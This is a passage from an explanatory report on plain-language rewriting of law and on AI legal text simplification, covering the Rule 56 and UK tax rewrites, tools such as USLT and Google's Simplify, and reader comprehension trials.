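The committee seems to have been careful. Before publication, different people checked the draft for changes of substance in five separate steps. The public then had ten months to comment. Eleven law professors and ten practising lawyers formed a group to review the entire set of rules, and fifteen other groups or individuals sent written comments. Only one comment directly addressed the change from "shall" to "should" in Rule 56. The new version took effect on 1 December 2007.

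By then the committee was working on changes to the substance of Rule 56. In August 2008 it published a draft and asked whether "should" was the right word. This time it received 48 written comments on the question, and 25 witnesses spoke about it at hearings. Defence lawyers, who appear to have organised a campaign, wanted "must", while lawyers who usually represent plaintiffs mostly defended "should". Many on each side said their word correctly translated the old rule.

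In 2009 the committee went back to "shall". Its style conventions allowed it to keep "sacred phrases", wording that had acquired a special meaning through use and case law. The committee wrote in its official note for the 2010 amendment, reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 56*, that "shall" had "acquired significance over many decades of use". In the current text, printed in CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the court "shall" grant summary judgment when the conditions are met and "should" give its reasons.

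According to Gensler, the amendment returned judges to the discretion they had before the restyling, "no more, no less". It did not settle how much discretion that was. Kimble called the return of "shall" "an incredible postscript" and objected that everyone now accepts that the word is ambiguous. It is, but the ambiguity was part of the rule. Lawyers had disagreed for decades about whether judges could refuse summary judgment, and "shall" left the question open. Any clearer word would have decided it for one side. A rewriter who may not change the law therefore sometimes has to keep an unclear word, and first has to recognise that it is unclear.

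### Understanding the sentence without knowing the law

Plain language advocates and their critics are partly arguing about different things. Kimble claims that a plain text can require the same things as the original. That is compatible with Rabeea Assy's argument, in *Can the Law Speak Directly to its Subjects?*, that the plain language movement has exaggerated how far plain wording can make the law intelligible to non-lawyers. Assy doubts that anyone can learn which facts matter in a case by reading a plain text.

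The restyled Rule 56 stated clearly that a party had to serve a motion for summary judgment at least 10 days before the hearing. But judges decide most of these motions without a hearing, and the deadline usually comes from a scheduling order that the judge makes for the particular case. The committee knew this but was only allowed to change the style, so it kept the old rule's outdated deadline. People representing themselves could have understood every word of the restyled rule and still missed the real deadline.

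Assy's argument is strongest for litigation, where the important rules are spread across court orders, local practice and past decisions. It is weaker for a letter that asks someone to return a form by Friday. Many texts that lay readers receive fall between these two, and drafters can help by telling readers which other rules apply and where to find them. The largest British attempt to rewrite law relied heavily on this technique.

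### The UK Tax Law Rewrite

In 1996 the UK government decided to rewrite its direct tax legislation, mostly the law on income and company taxes. It planned to revise more than 6,000 pages in five years, according to Accountancy Age's *Tax law revamp will rely on independent advice* (1996). Tax officials, private tax professionals and parliamentary drafters worked on the rewrite together. When the first draft clauses came out, the minister responsible said they had simpler language, shorter sentences and a more logical structure (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1997).

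The review was even more elaborate than the one for the American rules. A senior steering committee supervised the project, and a second committee of professional bodies and other interested parties met every month, according to Hansard (1998). For the Income Tax Act 2007 alone, the project published 30 papers of draft clauses between April 2004 and October 2005, then a complete draft bill, then two more papers. The UK Parliament also set up a committee of both Houses to check that each bill preserved "the effect of the existing law", apart from minor changes that might be desirable.

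Unlike the American committee, the project allowed small changes to the law. The 2007 Act restated the law "with minor changes", most of which clarified a provision, made it consistent with others, or brought it into line with the tax authority's existing practice. Announcing small changes is more honest than insisting that there are none, but it does not help with unintended changes, and a dispute about one of those reached the UK Supreme Court.

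In March 2010 a taxpayer called Derry bought shares for £500,000, and sold them for £85,500 that November, in the next tax year. Derry set the loss of £414,500 against income from the earlier year. The 2007 Act allows a taxpayer to choose either year. The tax authority, which suspected tax avoidance, pointed to an Act from 1970. Under a schedule to that Act, a claim that carries a loss back to an earlier year counts as relating to the later year. The authority demanded £95,546 in tax.

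The chapters of the 2007 Act on trading losses and employment losses each include a sentence making them "subject to" that schedule. The chapter on share losses is otherwise very similar but has no such sentence. Before 2007 the law made no material distinction between the three kinds of loss. The Upper Tribunal and the Court of Appeal both held that the schedule applied to share losses anyway, and the Court of Appeal thought the missing sentence might have been an oversight.

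The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *R v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2019). Lord Carnwath wrote that the 2007 Act was meant to be usable by "the reasonably informed taxpayer" and set out the calculation step by step. He thought it would be extraordinary if an obscure schedule in a different Act could, without warning, take away the right those steps led to. Making the answer depend on the history of the old provisions would, in his view, be "legal archaeology" and defeat the purpose of the rewrite. The authority had also missed its deadline for opening an enquiry into Derry's return for the earlier year, so it could no longer challenge the claim.

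The court did not speculate about why the sentence was missing, but its absence meant that share losses followed a different rule from the other two. Derry's lawyer suggested that the drafters might have added the "subject to" sentences to the other chapters because of a 2003 court ruling. If so, they created the difference by trying to be helpful. Readers who see exceptions mentioned in some parts of an Act will reasonably assume that there are none in the parts that don't mention any. A simplifier who explains two exceptions out of three can therefore mislead readers more than one who explains none.

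Judges have also had to decide how far they may look back at the old law when the new version is unclear. Lord Carnwath approved an earlier judge's view that courts should generally read a rewritten Act as a single code, without constantly comparing it with the provisions it replaced. Lady Arden agreed, but added that courts should respect Parliament's intention not to change the law and may consult earlier decisions on the old wording. The Upper Tribunal set out its own guidance on this in *Scambler*, according to Tax Journal's *Tax law rewrite project*. Even an accurate rewrite can still lead to new disputes. In another 2019 case, at the Court of Appeal, taxpayers accepted that a recent Supreme Court ruling applied to them for tax years up to 2006/07, but argued that it no longer did after the 2007 Act.

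### What the care achieved

Both projects produced plainer law that is still in use, and they sometimes also made it more exact. The 2007 Act turned "net income" from an informal idea into a defined step in the calculation. A Court of Appeal judge who ruled against Derry on the schedule welcomed the added "precision and clarity". This supports Kimble's view that plain drafting and precision usually go together.

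Making legal texts plain took a great deal of work. The American committee needed five years for one set of rules, after an attempt to restyle them all in one long meeting quickly stalled. The British project was planned for five years but ended after 14, according to Taxation's *Tax Law Rewrite*.

Even a careful editor would not have spotted these failures at once. "Should" was a deliberate choice, and the missing sentence in the tax Act was visible only to someone comparing three separate chapters with a schedule in another Act. Each problem became a serious dispute only when people with something to gain or lose began to argue about the wording. A reader who gets an explanation of a lease from a chatbot has no one to contest it until the landlord disagrees, and by then the reader may already have acted on it.

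The Law Reform Commission of Victoria thought that lawyers should ideally write legal texts in plain English from the beginning, so that nobody has to translate them. That would avoid the problem for new leases, policies and statutes, but not for those already in force.

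## How does automated simplification work, and where is it used?

Few organisations could fund the years of expert work that went into rewriting the American court rules or the British tax Acts, so researchers have tried to get programs to simplify the texts already in force. Early programs replaced hard words and split long sentences. Later ones learned from pairs of original and simplified passages. Most current tools prompt a general language model to simplify the text.

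### Replacing words and splitting sentences

One early system looked up hard words from Philippine bills in a thesaurus and chose a simpler synonym by fixed rules. Cemri, Çukur and Koç (2022), in *Unsupervised Simplification of Legal Texts*, replaced the thesaurus with a language model trained on legal documents. Their system, USLT, is out of date, but its separate steps make it easy to see where the meaning of a text changes.

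USLT first looks for hard words by measuring how common each word is in a collection of subtitles, which represent everyday English, and in 27,000 US Supreme Court cases. A word counts as hard if it is very rare in the subtitles or far more common in the court cases. USLT also uses a list of about 400 legal expressions, such as "actus reus", the act that makes up a crime.

The program then blanks out the hard words and passes the sentence to Legal-BERT, a model that predicts missing words. It keeps the 76 most likely suggestions for each gap and discards any that are hard, not real words, or the wrong part of speech. It scores the rest on five qualities: how probable they are according to Legal-BERT, how close they are in meaning to the original word, how well they fit the neighbouring words, how common they are, and how short they are. The highest-scoring word replaces the original. Finally,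 the program uses hand-written grammar rules to split the sentence into a core statement and shorter sentences that give its context.

USLT's published scoring formula favours common words over accurate ones. It rates how common a word is in subtitles on a seven-step scale, where each step means ten times as frequent and is worth 2 points. A perfect match in meaning earns only 1.42 points more than a word with no similarity, so an unrelated word can outscore a close synonym just by being ten times as common.

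In one test sentence, the plaintiff in a divorce must have lived in the state for at least a year before filing. USLT's version begins, "The spouse must have lived within the state at least one year." A second sentence adds that the spouse "was filing a bill for a divorce". Both people in a divorce are spouses, so the reader can no longer tell which of them must meet the residence requirement. USLT also drops the word "before". An older program replaced "plaintiff" with "defendant", which applies the requirement to the wrong person. Legal-BERT predicts words that fit a gap in a sentence, and "plaintiff", "spouse" and "defendant" all fit this one grammatically.

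Cemri and colleagues present the divorce example as a success. On 500 Supreme Court sentences, USLT beat five other systems on two readability formulas and roughly matched them on an automatic measure of meaning. That measure treats words as similar if they appear in similar contexts, so it does a poor job of distinguishing "plaintiff" from "defendant".

In *Text Simplification for Legal Domain*, Garimella, Sancheti and colleagues (2022) tried a similar word replacer on a lease. It changed both "Landlord" and "Tenant" to "owner", so the tenant's duty to repair damage they had caused became the owner's. It also changed "demised premises" (the rented property) to "deceased premises". A rule-based sentence splitter began its version of the same clause with "This is however."

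### Learning from pairs

Researchers borrowed the next method from machine translation, in which a model learns from sentences paired with their translations. For simplification, the model learns from difficult English sentences paired with simpler versions. Many of these pairs came from Wikipedia, whose volunteers also write a Simple English edition. Researchers matched its sentences with those in the standard English edition.

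Law had almost no comparable data. In 2022 Cemri and colleagues knew of no collection of legal sentences paired with simple versions, so they designed USLT to work without one. Wikipedia is a poor substitute. Garimella and colleagues found that contract clauses averaged about 130 words and punctuation marks, compared with 18 for the Simple English Wikipedia texts. They also trained a model on a small set of contract sentences that online workers had split and reworded, but it mostly copied its input and did about as well as the same model trained on Wikipedia sentences.

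Writing good training pairs takes people who understand both law and plain writing, and they may disagree about what makes a pair good. Garimella and colleagues had two legal experts rate the simplicity of 150 contract sentences and of the programs' versions. The experts' ratings agreed no better than chance. When they rewrote sentences themselves, one wrote colloquially and sometimes left out details that an average client might not need, while the other kept most of them. A model trained on pairs from both would have learned two different ways of simplifying.

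Training without pairs of original and simplified texts could badly distort the meaning. One model in the same study was trained with rewards for text that was fluent and simple and that covered the original's content. It turned the lease clause about repairs into a passage about a condition of employment and a notice sent by e-mail.

Public authorities have since become a source of paired texts, because some publish the same information in standard and simplified versions. Moreno's team used Spanish town hall notices. *LLMs for Easy Language Translation* (2025) pairs German government documents with easy-language versions and uses them to adapt small models from the Llama 3 family. These collections mostly contain public information, which differs from contracts and judgments.

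Two larger legal collections followed in 2026. One is SIMPLE-LAW, a curated set of more than 6,000 legal passages, each matched with a simplified version. *Decode the Law* (Rabbani, Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduced the collection and used it to compare two ways of getting small, freely available models to simplify text, which were including examples in the instructions and fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of one task. The fine-tuned models did significantly better on both simplification and factual consistency. The scores came from automatic measures, several of which reward overlap with a reference version, so part of the gain may be that the models learned the collection's style.

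Scalercio, Finatto and Paes (2026), in *LegalSim-PT*, built a far larger collection from whole Brazilian legal documents. They used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to simplify documents from six collections, producing 2.2 million pairs of original and simplified documents. They kept a pair only if the two documents scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity, the pair did well enough on a readability formula, and the simplified version used fewer different words than the original. This left 966,344 pairs, or 44 percent.

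The similarity filter turns each document into a single list of numbers, averaged over all its parts, so one missing deadline in a 600-word document would barely change that average. The filters also let through simple versions that are much shorter than the originals. Originals in the final collection average 628 words and simple versions 204, so many of the simple versions are closer to summaries.

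Three volunteers, two with a background in linguistics and one law graduate, checked a sample of 40 documents. They rated how well each simplified version kept the original's meaning. The average was 4.7 out of 5 for pairs the filters had scored highly and 4.3 for pairs that had only just passed. Each version received one rating, so the law graduate probably saw only some of them. Versions that were shortened less tended to score higher on meaning.

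Scalercio and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on the collection. They tested the models on held-out documents from the collection and on texts that Brazilian government websites had published in both original and simplified form. In the table, a higher readability score means an easier text. The simplification score compares the words that a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in the reference version.

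| Model | Test texts | Readability, before → after | Simplification score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | LegalSim-PT | 31.8 → 42.7 | 35.7 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | LegalSim-PT | 3.7 → 30.6 | 32.2 → 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Government websites | 0.7 → 6.5 | 35.6 → 30.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Government websites | 4.1 → 5.7 | 30.4 → 25.5 |

The large gains are on texts whose reference versions came from Qwen3-4B, which also wrote the training examples. The simplification score fell for both models on the government texts, though most of those are only a sentence or so long, which puts a model trained on whole documents at a disadvantage. Even so, the results are better evidence that the models learned to imitate Qwen3-4B than that they learned to simplify law.

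Fine-tuning also works best on material close to the task. In *Legal Lay Summarization*, Moro, Magnani and Ragazzi (2026) found that training data from the same branch of law produced better lay summaries than general legal data. A model trained on Brazilian court decisions may therefore be little help in simplifying a lease.

### Instructing a general model

A general language model can simplify a text when given an instruction, without special training. *Redefining Simplicity* (2025) compared models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with earlier specialised systems on general and medical texts. The general models scored better overall, and even a lightweight one did well. The method is useful in languages with few pairs of original and simplified texts to learn from. Le (2026), for example, tested four general models on Vietnamese legal texts.

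The instructions given to a model matter a great deal. One in *Redefining Simplicity* calls for simple sentences with "no clauses or conjunctions". That may be fine for an encyclopedia article, but much of a contract's legal meaning depends on conjunctions such as "if", "unless" and "or". A model that followed the instruction strictly would have to express every condition another way.

Some tools write the prompt for the user. *SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) describes a website from the Technical University of Dresden where people paste a text or upload a document and choose one of five audiences. An expert mode lets them replace single words or rephrase sentences. The choice of audience made little difference in the team's test on Wikipedia sentences. GPT-4o's versions for scientists scored at a US grade level of 6.3, and its versions for the general public at 6.2.

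The tool's showcase example is a scientific abstract about a program that sorts pictures. The original gives two error rates, one for the program's first guess and one for its first five guesses. The simplified version uses short words, but its statement that the program makes a mistake "only 37.5% of the top time" makes no sense.

### Google's refinement loop

Researchers usually improve an instruction by trial and error. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues automated this process at Google (*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, 2025). They wanted rewrites that neither add nor drop information. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) distinguishes this kind of rewriting from a summary or an explanation.

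The team used 123 short texts, averaging 62 words, and four roles for models from Google's Gemini family:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast model, rewrites every text according to the current instructions.
2. Gemini Ultra reads each new version and rates its readability from 1 to 10. The team had adjusted this rater's instructions to match people's judgments of 129 pairs of texts.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro breaks the original into single claims, matches each with a passage in the new version, and lists any claims in the new version that have no source. It then classifies the errors.
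4. Gemini 1.5 Pro also revises the instructions in the light of the results, and the next round begins.

Each type of error has a weight.

| Category | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A whole claim is missing | 2 |
| Loss | A claim is less specific | 1 |
| Loss | Nuance or connotation is missing | 2 |
| Gain | The new version adds something false | 4 |
| Gain | The new version adds something off topic | 1 |
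| Distortion | A claim is no longer factually right | 4 |
| Distortion | A claim is significantly less faithful | 3 |
| Distortion | A claim is slightly less faithful | 1 |

The weights for a text's errors add up to a total, which the system divides by 10. The score for a set of instructions is then:

score = average readability − average error score

A made-up lease clause shows how this works:

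> The tenant may end this lease by giving 30 days' written notice, unless rent is overdue.

Suppose one version reads, "You can end this lease by giving 30 days' notice in writing." It is short and gets 9 for readability. It omits the exception for overdue rent, which counts as one missing claim, so the error score is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Subtracting this from 9 gives 8.8. A second version adds, "You cannot do this while you owe rent." It has no errors, but it is a little longer and gets 8 for readability, so its result is 8.0. The first version scores higher even though it could mislead a tenant who owes rent.

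One point of readability counts as much as five missing claims or two and a half false ones. The weights reflect the team's own view of how serious each type of error is. They don't depend on what a particular claim means for the reader, so an exception that could lead to someone losing their home counts the same as a passing detail. The loop used the rule to compare instructions by their average score over all 123 texts, not to choose between two versions of a single clause, and people made the final choice from among the best instructions.

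The team stopped the loop after 824 rounds, when the scores were no longer improving, and added four examples to the chosen instructions. The loop changed only the instructions, not the rewriting model, although Marini (2025), in *How Simplify in the Google app makes complex text easier to understand*, writes on the company's blog that the model "effectively trained itself". Developers can therefore repeat the process with a newer model, which is useful because the Gemini 1.5 models are now several generations old.

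Google then tested the system on 4,563 readers, who answered questions about the simplified texts slightly more accurately than about the originals. The material included five legal passages. One, from a California form for people selling a home, warns that the water heater may not be "anchored, braced, or strapped" as a section of the state's safety code requires. The simplified version keeps the reference to the section but warns only that the heater "might not be fastened properly", so a buyer still has to look up the section and has less idea of what to check for.

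In a sample rental contract, tenants who break their obligations "suffer the full legal and financial consequences". The simplified version warns them of "legal and financial problems", which is easier to read. But a tenant might take this as a prediction of trouble, whereas under the original they accept liability. The change would probably lower the score by a few tenths of a point at most.

### Public bodies and courts

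German-speaking administrations have adopted these tools early. The Swiss canton of Zurich started a pilot project in autumn 2023 and published the resulting app for other public bodies to use, according to its *Simply simplify language*. Staff choose a language model, and the app instructs it to follow the rules of plain or easy language. The app also coaches writers by commenting on a text sentence by sentence and scoring how understandable it is, according to opensource.admin.ch's *Sprache vereinfachen*, an entry in Switzerland's official software catalogue. Coaching is safer than automatic rewriting for texts with legal effects, because an official who knows the case still does the writing.

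A second version of the software runs inside an authority's own publishing system, with no screen for staff, so that simplification "can happen automatically" (opensource.admin.ch, *Sprache vereinfachen (API)*). How the authority sets up that system determines whether anyone reads the simplified text before it is published.

In Germany, the company SUMM AI sells a tool that automatically drafts easy-language texts. Its brochure suggests using it for websites, descriptions of services such as housing benefit, house rules, and official decisions and their templates. The brochure presents checking and editing the drafts before publication as an option for staff. Its examples of users include press and communications officers, who can judge well whether a text is easy to read but may not know which condition in a benefit decision matters.

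According to a separate information sheet from SUMM AI, the tool is also part of Integreat, an information platform for immigrants that more than 80 German towns and municipalities use. Their staff can simplify a German text and publish it in a few clicks. Most of the material on Integreat is general information, so a mistake would usually do less harm than one in a letter that refuses someone money.

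Some rules of easy language are awkward for legal texts. PHBern's *Leichte Sprache* (2026), a Swiss guide for administrations, tells writers to avoid the passive and the subjunctive. German officials use the subjunctive to report what someone has alleged without accepting that it is true. If a program only changes the verb, "the applicant is said to be unable to work" becomes "the applicant cannot work", which presents a claim as a finding. A careful writer would add "the applicant says".

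Commercial tools can also encourage staff to write for the score. In *Senseful Consense*, Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) used two common German-language tools to write simple descriptions of what websites do with personal data, for use in cookie banners. Capito.ai was trained on more than 6,000 translation projects and offers three levels of difficulty, while Wortliga rewrites texts and rates their readability. The researchers generated new versions until the readability score stopped improving, and sometimes changed a word by hand, such as "advertisement" to "ad". The banner text went from a level suitable for college graduates to one suitable for 12- or 13-year-olds. The researchers point out that simpler words cannot make up for information missing from a banner.

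Simplification might matter most for social benefits, because people who cannot follow the paperwork may not claim what they are owed. A project in Zurich is developing an AI tool that puts social welfare documents into plain language, and plans field experiments to test whether more people then claim benefits, according to its funder, DIZH (2025). The partners include the cantonal welfare office and the city office that pays supplementary pension benefits. The project runs until 2028, according to ZHAW, one of the universities involved.

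Brazil has the clearest requirement for human review. In 2025, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, updated its rules on AI with Resolution 615. The resolution requires transparency when generative AI is used to help produce judicial decisions, and requires judges to supervise, review and intervene. The council has also pressed courts to write more plainly, and researchers are developing tools to help, such as the one in *LinguagemSimples* (Sansão and Leles, 2026), which simplifies court decisions automatically. Simplifying a finished decision doesn't help produce it, so it isn't clear that the resolution's requirements apply. But losing parties may rely on the simplified version when they decide whether to appeal, so judges have good reason to check it too.

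In the United States, some of the interest is in simplifying the law itself. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested whether language models could do the groundwork for streamlining state laws. They used a comparison of unemployment insurance law in the 50 states, a document that government lawyers spend six months updating each year. The models were useful for preliminary research but far less accurate than promoters of the idea had promised. Mistakes in this work would be more serious than mistakes in a leaflet, because a legislature that relied on them could change the binding text for everyone.

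### Tools for readers

Google added its system to the Google app for iPhones in May 2025 as a feature called Simplify. A reader selects a passage on a web page and taps a button, and the app sends the passage to a Gemini Flash model together with the instructions from the loop. The result can be longer than the original, because the model explains terms and is supposed to keep every detail.

According to Marini, the app splits long selections into chunks, simplifying the first immediately and the others as the reader scrolls down. This suits a news article better than a contract. If someone selects only the promise of cover in an insurance policy, the model does not receive the policy's definitions and will probably explain "Flood" in its everyday sense. Early testers also used Simplify as a dictionary, so Google changed the instructions to always explain a single selected word. That could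 mislead someone who selects a word with a special legal meaning.

Law firms have begun to offer similar services. Manak Solicitors in Kent launched a "Legalese Translator" in 2026, according to Dimitrov (2026). People can upload employment contracts, tenancy agreements and court judgments, and choose a tone for the summary, such as "Gen Z", "Boomer" or "Sassy". A humorous summary may be memorable but incomplete.

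Many readers will paste their document into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Someone who uploads a whole policy gives the chatbot the definitions that Simplify might miss, and can ask about anything that is still unclear. But the reader then writes the instruction. A prompt such as "What does this mean?" lets the model summarise, explain or advise, and unlike Google's instructions, it does not tell the model to keep every claim.

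## Does a simplified version help people understand and act?

A few researchers have tested whether simplifying a real document changes what its recipients do, but those documents were simplified by hand. Studies of AI-simplified versions mostly use quizzes about short texts to measure understanding.

### A court summons

Police officers in New York City hand out summonses for minor offences such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. The recipient has to appear in court 60 to 90 days later. Anyone who misses the date faces an arrest warrant and commits a separate offence, with a possible fine of $250 and up to 15 days in jail. In 2015 about 40 percent of recipients missed it.

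The old form made the court date easy to overlook. It gave much of its space to the offence and to details such as the defendant's height, weight and hair colour. The date came near the bottom, below information about the police officer, and the warrant appeared only on the back. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) describe in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* how they redesigned the form with the city, the police and the courts. The new form has the date and place of the hearing at the top and a warning about the warrant in bold type on the front.

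Each officer carried one pad of forms and switched to the new version when the old pad ran out or a supervisor handed out new ones. The researchers could therefore compare people who received an officer's last old forms with people who received the same officer's first new ones. This regression discontinuity design works almost as well as assigning the forms at random if nothing else changes at the switch. The two groups had similar records and offences. With the new form, the share of people who missed court fell by 6.2 percentage points from 47 percent, so about one in eight of those who would have missed their date turned up.

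In an online experiment, 725 New Yorkers imagined receiving either the old form or the new one and answered questions after a short unrelated task. Of those who saw the new form, 38 percent remembered the court date, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the old one. The share who knew that missing court would lead to a warrant was 52 percent with the new form and 41 percent with the old. Most people still could not recall the date, which is a good reason to make a form easy to consult again.

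The researchers then tested text messages, this time in a randomized trial of 23,243 people who had received the new form and given the police a mobile number. Of those who received no messages, 37.9 percent missed court. Three reminders in the week before the hearing cut this to 29.9 percent. Messages that gave the date, the place and the consequences of not appearing worked better than messages that gave the date and place and urged people to make a plan.

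The redesign mostly moved information to a better place and changed little of the wording. It still counts as plain language under the ISO standard, but a program that rewrites a document sentence by sentence would have left the court date at the bottom of the form.

### A tax credit

The earned income tax credit is a US government payment to people with low earnings, who claim it through the tax system. About a quarter of those entitled to it do not claim it. To find out why, Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. They wrote to 35,050 people in California who seemed eligible but had not claimed their credit for 2009, even after one reminder from the agency. Each mailing contained a notice, a one-page worksheet and a stamped envelope. To claim, people only had to sign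 the worksheet and post it. A typical recipient had an income of about $14,000 and could expect more than $500.

The researchers varied the notice and the worksheet. Of the people who received the standard version, 14 percent claimed. With a clearer layout or a shorter worksheet, 23 percent did. When the headline of the simpler notice also gave the range of possible payments, 31 percent claimed. Messages meant to make claiming less embarrassing, or to reassure people about the time it would take and the penalties for mistakes, made no difference.

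These are large effects for a change to a letter, but even with the best letter, more than two thirds of the intended recipients did not get the money. They had already missed two chances to claim, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. Among people with dependants, simplification helped the lowest earners most. It may have helped Hispanic households less because of language barriers, which shorter English sentences would not remove.

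The shorter worksheet was simpler partly because it left out some eligibility questions. The tax agency could safely drop them because it knew every recipient already met those conditions. A chatbot shortening the same worksheet for a stranger would not have that information, and a missing condition could lead someone to claim money they would have to repay. The headline about the payment had almost as much effect as the simplification, and it worked by adding information. A tool told to add nothing could not have supplied the amount if the original letter did not mention it.

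### Documents that few people read

The summons and the tax letter are short, and each asks the reader to do one thing that matters to them. Privacy notices and online terms are usually long, and most people just want to get past them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. People also pay little attention to cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask for permission to collect data. Bećirović and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 68 percent of visitors closed or ignored the banner, and 0.4 percent opened the detailed settings.

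In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) asked people intimate questions about their sexual behaviour and showed them either a conventional privacy notice or a simplified one. One simplified version resembled a warning label. Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on what people understood, what they were willing to reveal, or what rights they expected to have.

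This result is a serious problem for a company or regulator that hopes to protect customers by simplifying the terms they click through. It matters less when readers seek out a simplified version themselves. Someone who pastes a tenancy agreement into a chatbot has already decided to find out what it contains, often because a dispute has begun. Participants in the privacy experiment had no such reason to read, and neither did those in most of the experiments on AI.

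### Google's trial

In 2025 Guidroz and colleagues published a much larger trial of AI simplification than any before it, using the system Google developed through its automated refinement loop. They recruited 4,563 people through a survey platform and gave each person short excerpts, from a set of 31, on one of six subjects: medical research; biology; law; finance; literature and philosophy; or aerospace and computer science. After each excerpt, readers answered two multiple-choice questions with five options and rated their confidence in each answer. People with a background in a subject could not take part in that subject's test.

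Within each subject, the researchers assigned people at random to one of six groups:

- Three groups could look back at the text while they answered. One had the original, one had the simplified version, and one had both.
- The other three groups had the same choice of texts, but could not go back to them once the questions began.

Among readers who could look back at the text, those given the original answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly, and those given the simplified version answered 48.2 percent correctly. Random guessing would give 20 percent. The 3.9-point gain (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3) is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers who could not look back scored up to about 9 points lower but gained about as much from simplification.

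Much of the gain came from the medical articles, which produced a rise of 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Because the medical articles had about a sixth of the readers, the other five subjects must have gained only about 2 points on average. Biology and literature, averaged together, cannot have gained anything, or the overall figure would be higher.

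#### Is the legal result significant?

Guidroz and colleagues describe the gain for law as significant, but they report no confidence interval for it. The interval for the medical result runs from 8.7 to 20.6, or about 6 points on either side of the estimate. The law test had almost as many readers (806, compared with 783) and the same number of questions, so its interval should be about as wide, unless legal scores varied much less from reader to reader. The interval for the 3.5-point gain in law would then run from about −2.5 to 9.5 points, which includes zero, so the gain is probably not significant on its own. Confirming a gain of that size would take roughly three times as many readers.

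Only two of the five legal texts, the sample rental contract and the California form for home sellers, resemble anything a lay reader might have to sign. The other three come from Wikipedia articles on doctrines such as estoppel, which stops people from going back on certain earlier statements or positions.

Some of the questions are weak too. One asks why, according to the seller's form, the swimming pool might not be safe, and the answer marked correct is that the barrier "might automatically close". The form's actual warning is that the barrier may not meet safety standards, and a self-closing pool gate normally protects children. With only ten legal questions, one faulty question could noticeably affect the result.

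The trial is good evidence that AI simplification can help people understand difficult prose, particularly in medicine, but at best weak evidence that it does so for legal texts. The recall experiments on contracts found larger gains, of roughly 7 to 12 points, but the researchers reworded those contracts themselves and measured memory differently.

#### Confidence

Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident, by an average of 0.24 steps on a five-step scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". They found the task easier as well, by 0.33 steps. For law, the rise in confidence was significant, though the gain in correct answers was not. Confidence also rose significantly for biology and literature, where readers on average did no better on the questions. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor measure of understanding.

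More than half the answers from readers of the simplified texts were wrong, yet these readers were on average surer of their answers than people who had read the original. More confidence is welcome when people have understood correctly, because someone who rightly thinks they are entitled to a tax credit but is not sure may never send the form.

The danger is greater if the simplified version is wrong, like the shortened lease clause that lost its exception for tenants who owe rent. A tenant who cannot understand the original has an obvious reason to ask an advice centre, but one who reads the short version will probably just send the notice. Readers who struggle with difficult wording at least know they might have misunderstood it, and simplification removes that warning even when the new version is accurate.

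The trial cannot show how often simplification distorted or dropped content. Readers did worse on some questions after simplification, but Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether distortion or chance caused this. They wrote the questions from the originals without seeing the simplified versions, so readers should have scored lower if a simplified version had lost the fact a question asked about. But with two questions per text, most of the facts went untested.

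### Court rulings and legal stories

Earlier trials are mainly of historical interest because they used models that are now several generations old. *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of US Supreme Court decisions on 120 people in July 2023. GPT-4 condensed the court's own synopsis of each case and then rewrote the result for a reading age of about 12 or 13. The 15 cases covered subjects such as abortion, affirmative action and police searches. Each participant read summaries of about five cases, each written either by GPT-4 or by legal professionals from the website Justia.

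Almost everyone could identify the area of law, whichever summary they read. People who read the GPT-4 version correctly said which way the court had decided about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 70 percent for readers of the Justia summaries. They also thought the text was clearer and were more willing to send it to a friend, and this preference was strongest among people without a college degree.

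The researchers compared two summaries and did not test anyone on the decisions themselves. The Justia summaries had a readability score typical of texts for university graduates, so the GPT-4 versions had an advantage with a general audience. The question about the outcome had only two possible answers, and the cases were famous enough for some people to remember the result from the news. The trial suggests that summaries for the public should use everyday language, but it does not show that readers could safely act on them.

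The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to persuade the reader to agree with the court's reasoning, because earlier drafts had introduced counterarguments that were not in the decision. This instruction might be acceptable for a summary of a ruling that the reader has no stake in. But a losing party deciding whether to appeal would need to know where the reasoning is weak.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling*, left the difficult text unchanged and added an example. They took definitions of ten legal concepts from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a short story to illustrate each one. Half of the 136 participants read only the definitions, and the other half also read the stories. Everyone then answered three questions about each concept they had read about. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

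| Question | Native English speakers: definition only → with story | Non-native speakers: definition only → with story |
|---|---|---|
| What does the concept mean? | 93 → 91 | 89 → 91 |
| What would happen in this situation? | 79 → 74 | 72 → 82 |
| What is a limit or exception? | 78 → 84 | 69 → 85 |

Only the non-native speakers' gains on the second and third questions were statistically significant. Those questions are more useful to someone with a legal problem, because the effect of a contract or letter on a person depends on particular situations and exceptions. Both groups also found the concepts more relevant to their own lives after reading a story.

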